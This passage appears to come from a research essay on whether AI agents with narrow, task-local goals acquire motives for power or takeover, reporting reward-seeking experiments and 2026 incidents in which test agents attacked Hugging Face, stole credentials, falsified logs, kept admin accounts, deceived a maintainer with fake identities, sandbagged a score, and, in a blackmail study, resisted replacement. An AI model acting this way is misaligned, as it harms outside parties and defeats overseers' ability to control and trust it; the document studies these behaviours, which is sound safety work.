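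The late checkpoint adjusted its behaviour to its beliefs about what would earn a reward, which is much closer to having a goal than to having a fixed habit. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises when they got in the way would have broken them whatever it had read about the grader.

The researchers found something similar in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding-style preference, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had probably learned more than how to do that.

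But the main result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In December 2026, the LessWrong contributor vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear (vigji 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the method may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

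### How wide a reward-seeker's goal could be

Even if training produces an AI that wants a high score, its goal could be narrow or broad. It might care only about the score for its current task. Or it might want high scores on every task it will ever do, and therefore care about the computers that record them and the people who decide what to reward. Either kind of AI would break the promise to the supervisor if it expected a better score from doing so.

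The first kind of agent has very little reason to take over the world. It would have to complete the takeover before the grader recorded the score, and its developers could easily give it a high score. The business-planning AI that Sam Marks imagined was an exception only because it could take control of its computers before its session ended.

An agent with a goal about one task has longer to pursue it if the score can change after the task ends. If developers sometimes discover cheating months later and correct their records, an agent that wanted the *corrected* score to be high would have a reason to interfere with the developers for months.

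Caring about future tasks makes a motive for takeover more likely, but the size of the effect depends on how the agent adds up its scores. In an invented example, an agent averages 0.9 out of 1 by working honestly. A successful takeover would give it perfect scores, and a failed one would give it zero.

| What the agent wants | Honest work | Successful takeover | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
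| A high score on this task | 0.9 | 1 | More than 90% |
| A high average over its next 1,000 tasks | 0.9 | 1 | More than 90% |
| The highest possible total, if its developers will retire it after 1,000 tasks | 900 | 1,000,000 | More than 0.09% |

The second agent has more time than the first, so it might find a takeover more practical, but it still has little to gain. The third could use its power to avoid retirement and set itself a million easy tasks, so its motive is almost as strong as the bug-hating agent's, even though it only wants a number in a computer. The danger comes from pursuing an open-ended total that control over the world could keep increasing.

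An agent could also be deceptively aligned and seek high scores only to protect some other goal. Its motive for takeover would then depend on that goal, which could concern anything from one server to the whole world. Højmark and colleagues say their method doesn't distinguish this agent from one that wants reward for its own sake.

Such an agent could also want something other than reward. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, training would favour a family of simple motivations about equally, and there is no special reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. For example, an AI that wanted training to reinforce its behaviour would earn the same scores as one that wanted the scores themselves. The essay also says it is far from certain that AIs will develop any of these motivations.

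### Telling the versions apart

The best evidence would come from choices in which the present score and later scores conflict. Barak and Edelman's example of a coding AI that writes its own future tests suggests such a choice. Suppose the agent can write a faulty test that lowers today's score by 0.2 but raises tomorrow's by 0.5. An agent that cares about its total score should write the test, while one that cares only about today's score should not. The experiment should use a trade-off unlike any in training, because an agent that has worked on long projects may have learned a habit of sacrificing early scores.

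Researchers could combine this with the method of conflicting beliefs. They would teach one copy of a model that high scores lead developers to give it more tasks in future, and teach another copy that high scores lead developers to retire it. If both copies worked equally hard for a high score, that would be some evidence that the model's goal was local. If the second copy began to do badly on purpose, its goal would almost certainly extend beyond the present task.

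Another useful test would be to see what an agent does once its score is final, or when it believes nobody is grading it. An agent that wanted only the present score should then have nothing left to work for. If the agent kept trying to access the grading system, it would probably be thinking about later scores. The test would need repeating in different settings, because an agent in the habit of exploring computers might look into the grading system without any purpose.

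Models' written reasoning is a less reliable guide. Two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of test transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because it thought a perfect score would look suspicious. Hiding the cheat could serve a plan for the future, but an agent that only wanted to avoid losing marks that day would also do it.

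Researchers can instead study models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which this kind of monitoring found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This result doesn't show whether the model cared about one grader or all of them.

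These methods are becoming more important because newer models' written reasoning is less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Asking a model directly may not help much either. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a model chose what users wanted over what the grader wanted, and explained that graders would reward this choice.

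## What AI agents with local tasks have done

In July 2026, AI agents taking security tests attacked real organisations in two separate incidents. Each agent had one small task with a clear end, and nobody had asked it to attack anyone outside the test. The incidents give some idea of how far capable agents will go for a local task. The conditions were unusual, though, because in both cases the testers had switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking so they could measure everything the models could do.

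### The attack on Hugging Face

The first incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI was using to test its models. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

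Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified weakness can't be used to break in. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Agents stuck on these tasks had little to lose, like the stuck coding agent in the earlier calculation, and they looked for other ways to pass. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the same message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there.

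About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the servers that run its live service and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, in which the agents looked for solutions online instead of solving their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account of the agents' main motive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

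They found that many agents already had the flag they needed. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their instructions said they would fail unless they got it through the specified weakness, and a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated grader would check the record of their work. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the check they expected.

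The agents hoped that Hugging Face would have records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the grading worked. METR used an AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
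| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI judged that about 60 percent of the agents were mainly interested in the grader and about 30 percent in solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. It thinks the two motives often overlapped, since an agent could also use the records to learn about the grader.

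On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nearly everything in the table is a means to that end. This includes the third reason, which is the most relevant to takeover. Two-thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or passwords that could be useful for many purposes, which is power in the sense used here, and they didn't need a world-spanning goal to want it.

However, the agents don't seem to have considered very carefully whether the attack was worthwhile. METR found that they often had no clear idea how it would help and hoped to find something interesting. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers knew that another agent had already searched one set of records and found nothing. It carried on because it had plenty of time left and thought that other records might contain new ideas. A pure maximiser might do the same if exploring had no downside,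 but so might an agent that had learned to try everything.

The agents also knew they were going too far. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents had some inhibitions, in Carlsmith's sense, but they were usually too weak to change what the agents did.

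### Where they stopped

The attack faded mainly because of events outside the agents' control. Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects some outside process shut them down, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Those agents' next actions are some evidence about their motives. One considered getting a new password for another service, then decided to wait. Another thought the system was probably overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. A third posted on the message board that its password no longer worked. None of them treated losing access as a threat it had to overcome whatever the consequences.

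An agent that had organised much of the earlier work also seems to have lost interest before the end. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test, but the agents it sent to check found no connection, and it then stopped working on the attack. We would expect this of an agent that wanted access only as a means to its task, though its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

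A few agents held back for ethical reasons. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another had a password that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, but kept using its other stolen access. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for permission to see it, but checked with the board first. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, though many of the same agents soon broke into the company's servers.

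None of the agents told a human what was happening. METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so. One thought that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

METR found very little reasoning by the agents about hiding from people. The clearest cases of such hiding were innocuous descriptions that agents attached to malicious files on Hugging Face. An agent planning to take control from humans would have had good reason to worry about what humans could see. The agents put far more effort into deceiving the grader they imagined than into deceiving people. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in falsifying small parts of it.

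Much of this evidence comes from the agents' own reasoning, which may not always reveal why they acted. The agents wrote openly about cheating, which makes it less likely that they were hiding a larger plan. But METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR acknowledges that this may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

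### Persistence and rewards for cheating

OpenAI traces the incident partly to reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no option for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and also earned a reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

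The message board had a similar history. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began answering them. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they generalised from this to cooperating wherever they could.

Persistence made these habits more dangerous. The models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. An agent that abandoned an impossible task after an hour would have had much less opportunity to find the other agents. But persistence also makes an agent useful for difficult work, so developers can't simply remove it through training.

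The attack therefore looks like something that could happen when a habit carries over to a new setting, as studies of training and generalisation would suggest. The agents had learned that they could often get around obstacles, and they applied this lesson to another company's servers.

After the incident, OpenAI ran similar tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its ordinary products. With these, the models' tendency to break into outside systems could be more than 100 times lower. The tendency therefore depended heavily on the setting, which is evidence against the models having a fixed goal of gaining access. It also makes the incident a poor guide to how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

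### Deceiving a maintainer to pass a test

The second incident took place at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, but hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

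Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in one of its 35 runs, or about 3 percent. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful programs.

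The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm outside the test, but thought some of the attempts had come close to succeeding. The agents didn't attack AISI itself or try to break out of the environment that separated them from its other systems. They already had internet access, so they had less reason to break out than OpenAI's agents did.

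AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the agent think there was no solution within the rules, which again left it with little to lose. But some agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed, so being stuck can't be the whole explanation. An agent may also reach outside its task because it thinks an improper route will be easier, or because it habitually explores every route.

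### Whether Mythos 5 thought the people were real

In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the test. If it believed this, the incident doesn't show that it would lie to people it thought were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by replaying the test in simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently concluded that its targets weren't real, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

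In the same replays, AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. If Mythos 5 had attacked mainly because it sincerely believed the people were fictional, this information should have greatly reduced the attacks. The model may instead have adopted the belief because it made the attack seem acceptable. An agent that can talk itself out of its inhibitions is restrained much less by them, even if it describes them perfectly when asked. Anthropic called the conduct in the original incident a severe form of dishonesty.

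Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Their better behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence of what they would do outside a test.

Mistaken beliefs played a larger part in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. These cases are weak evidence about motive because the models' instructions implied that their targets weren't real. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly for signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although Anthropic's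 first, smaller search had missed one of the four.

### Experiments that change the conflict

Real incidents differ in too many ways to show which features caused an attack. In the blackmail study mentioned earlier, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately varied the situation. They gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others its plans now conflicted with the model's goal.

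Either change was enough to make some models blackmail an executive or leak company secrets. Without either change, the models almost never did. Some also resisted being replaced by a model that would pursue the same goal. A system that cared only about that goal would have had little reason to object, since its successor could do the work. The models that resisted may have placed some value on their own survival, or imitated characters in stories about threatened machines.

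These results show that conflict with an employer can lead a model to act against that employer, but they don't settle whether the scope of the model's goal matters. In a typical version, the goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness, which is much broader than passing one test. To test the effect of scope, researchers would need to keep the threat the same and compare, for example, a model told to finish one report by five o'clock with one told to help the whole industry succeed for decades.

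Later simulations are closer to the local case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model's only instruction was to complete a security exercise. With the hacking filters off, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the reverse in browsing and office work. An AI generated everything the model saw in AISI's simulations, which kept the public safe but makes the result harder to apply to real targets.

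### Spillover without a plan for control

People who think a local goal is enough for a takeover motive can cite these attacks, which began with narrow goals. Each of OpenAI's agents needed one piece of data, and AISI's needed another. To get the data, agents deceived strangers, stole passwords and broke into a company unrelated to their work. OpenAI's agents also sought more access at each step. None of this required a goal that training had broadened by accident.

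But an agent can have a motive for spillover without having one for takeover. In the published accounts, the agents didn't aim to rule anyone or to prevent people from ever regaining control. They wanted information about a grader or a way into a practice network, and a few stolen passwords were enough to pursue it. This is closer to the small theft described earlier than to a takeover.

The strongest objection to this reassuring reading is what agents did on OpenAI's own systems. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent created an administrator account that would remain available after the agent's immediate use of it. When OpenAI cleaned up in July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had made. These agents did seek access that would last at least for a while. OpenAI considers this behavior a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests, and METR isn't sure whether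 or how agents used the administrator access they gained on 13 July. Keeping access because it might be useful later is different from trying to make human control impossible, but an agent could do the first as a step towards the second.

It is also unclear how much similarly modest aims would protect people from more capable agents. Nothing OpenAI's agents could do with Hugging Face's servers would have guaranteed a pass, and taking over more of the world wouldn't have told them much more about the grader. Further power was of little use to them, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if it had been useful and easy to get. METR's investigation didn't cover whether they would have been willing to do something much more harmful in other circumstances.

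One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last. That seems a reasonable view of what AI agents can now do without permission, but the attack is much weaker evidence that they want to take over.

### When agents worked for the group

The attack is harder to classify because many agents stopped working only for themselves. The board's larger projects aimed to find a method of cheating that would work on everyone's tasks. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help them, and those running out of time passed their notes to others. One agent that had started the board handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and much more time. METR found a few explicit trades, but no sign that agents were trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

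Some agents went further and gave up their own chance of passing. The group could run certain experiments on the grading only if an agent risked wrecking its own task. Coordinators looked for volunteers that were running out of time and sometimes pressured them. One coordinator told a reluctant agent that the agent had already spoiled its score by seeing the flag, and that the information could save hundreds of others. Another agent had plenty of time left but agreed to end its run, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

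That sentence suggests that a very weak concern for the group could have been enough. In an invented example, an agent values its own success at 1 and each other agent's success at 0.001. It can give up its own chance of passing to run an experiment that would raise the chances of 300 others by 5 percentage points each, which is worth 300 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.015 to it. The agent should make the sacrifice if its own chance is 1 percent, but not if it is 90 percent, because it would then give up sixty times as much as it gained.

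At least one agent refused, putting its own task ahead of concern for the group. It had proposed a series of these experiments, but when its turn came, it thought a more ambitious version would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent to its task. It removed the experiment and submitted its work.

The sacrifices are evidence against the expectation that AI agents will protect their own existence, as the coffee robot would. Some agents were willing to stop because others could carry on, so they had apparently come to want something that didn't depend on their own survival.

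The agents' goal was broader than any one task. It was close to the second form of the test-passing agent's goal, to make tests pass wherever there are tests, although in practice it was mostly limited to ExploitGym. The goal may have grown in scope, but there are simpler explanations. OpenAI had trained the models to cooperate, and the models may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Some agents joined whatever team was active without considering whether it would help anyone, which looks more like a habit than a new final goal.

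Even a habit of helping other agents can remove some of the protection that local tasks seem to offer. A group can keep working past one agent's deadline if new agents keep arriving and earlier ones leave them things they can use. In AISI's test, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

The same thing happened at OpenAI on a larger scale. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store six days after Hugging Face had shut out the first group, though no single agent had needed to plan that far ahead.
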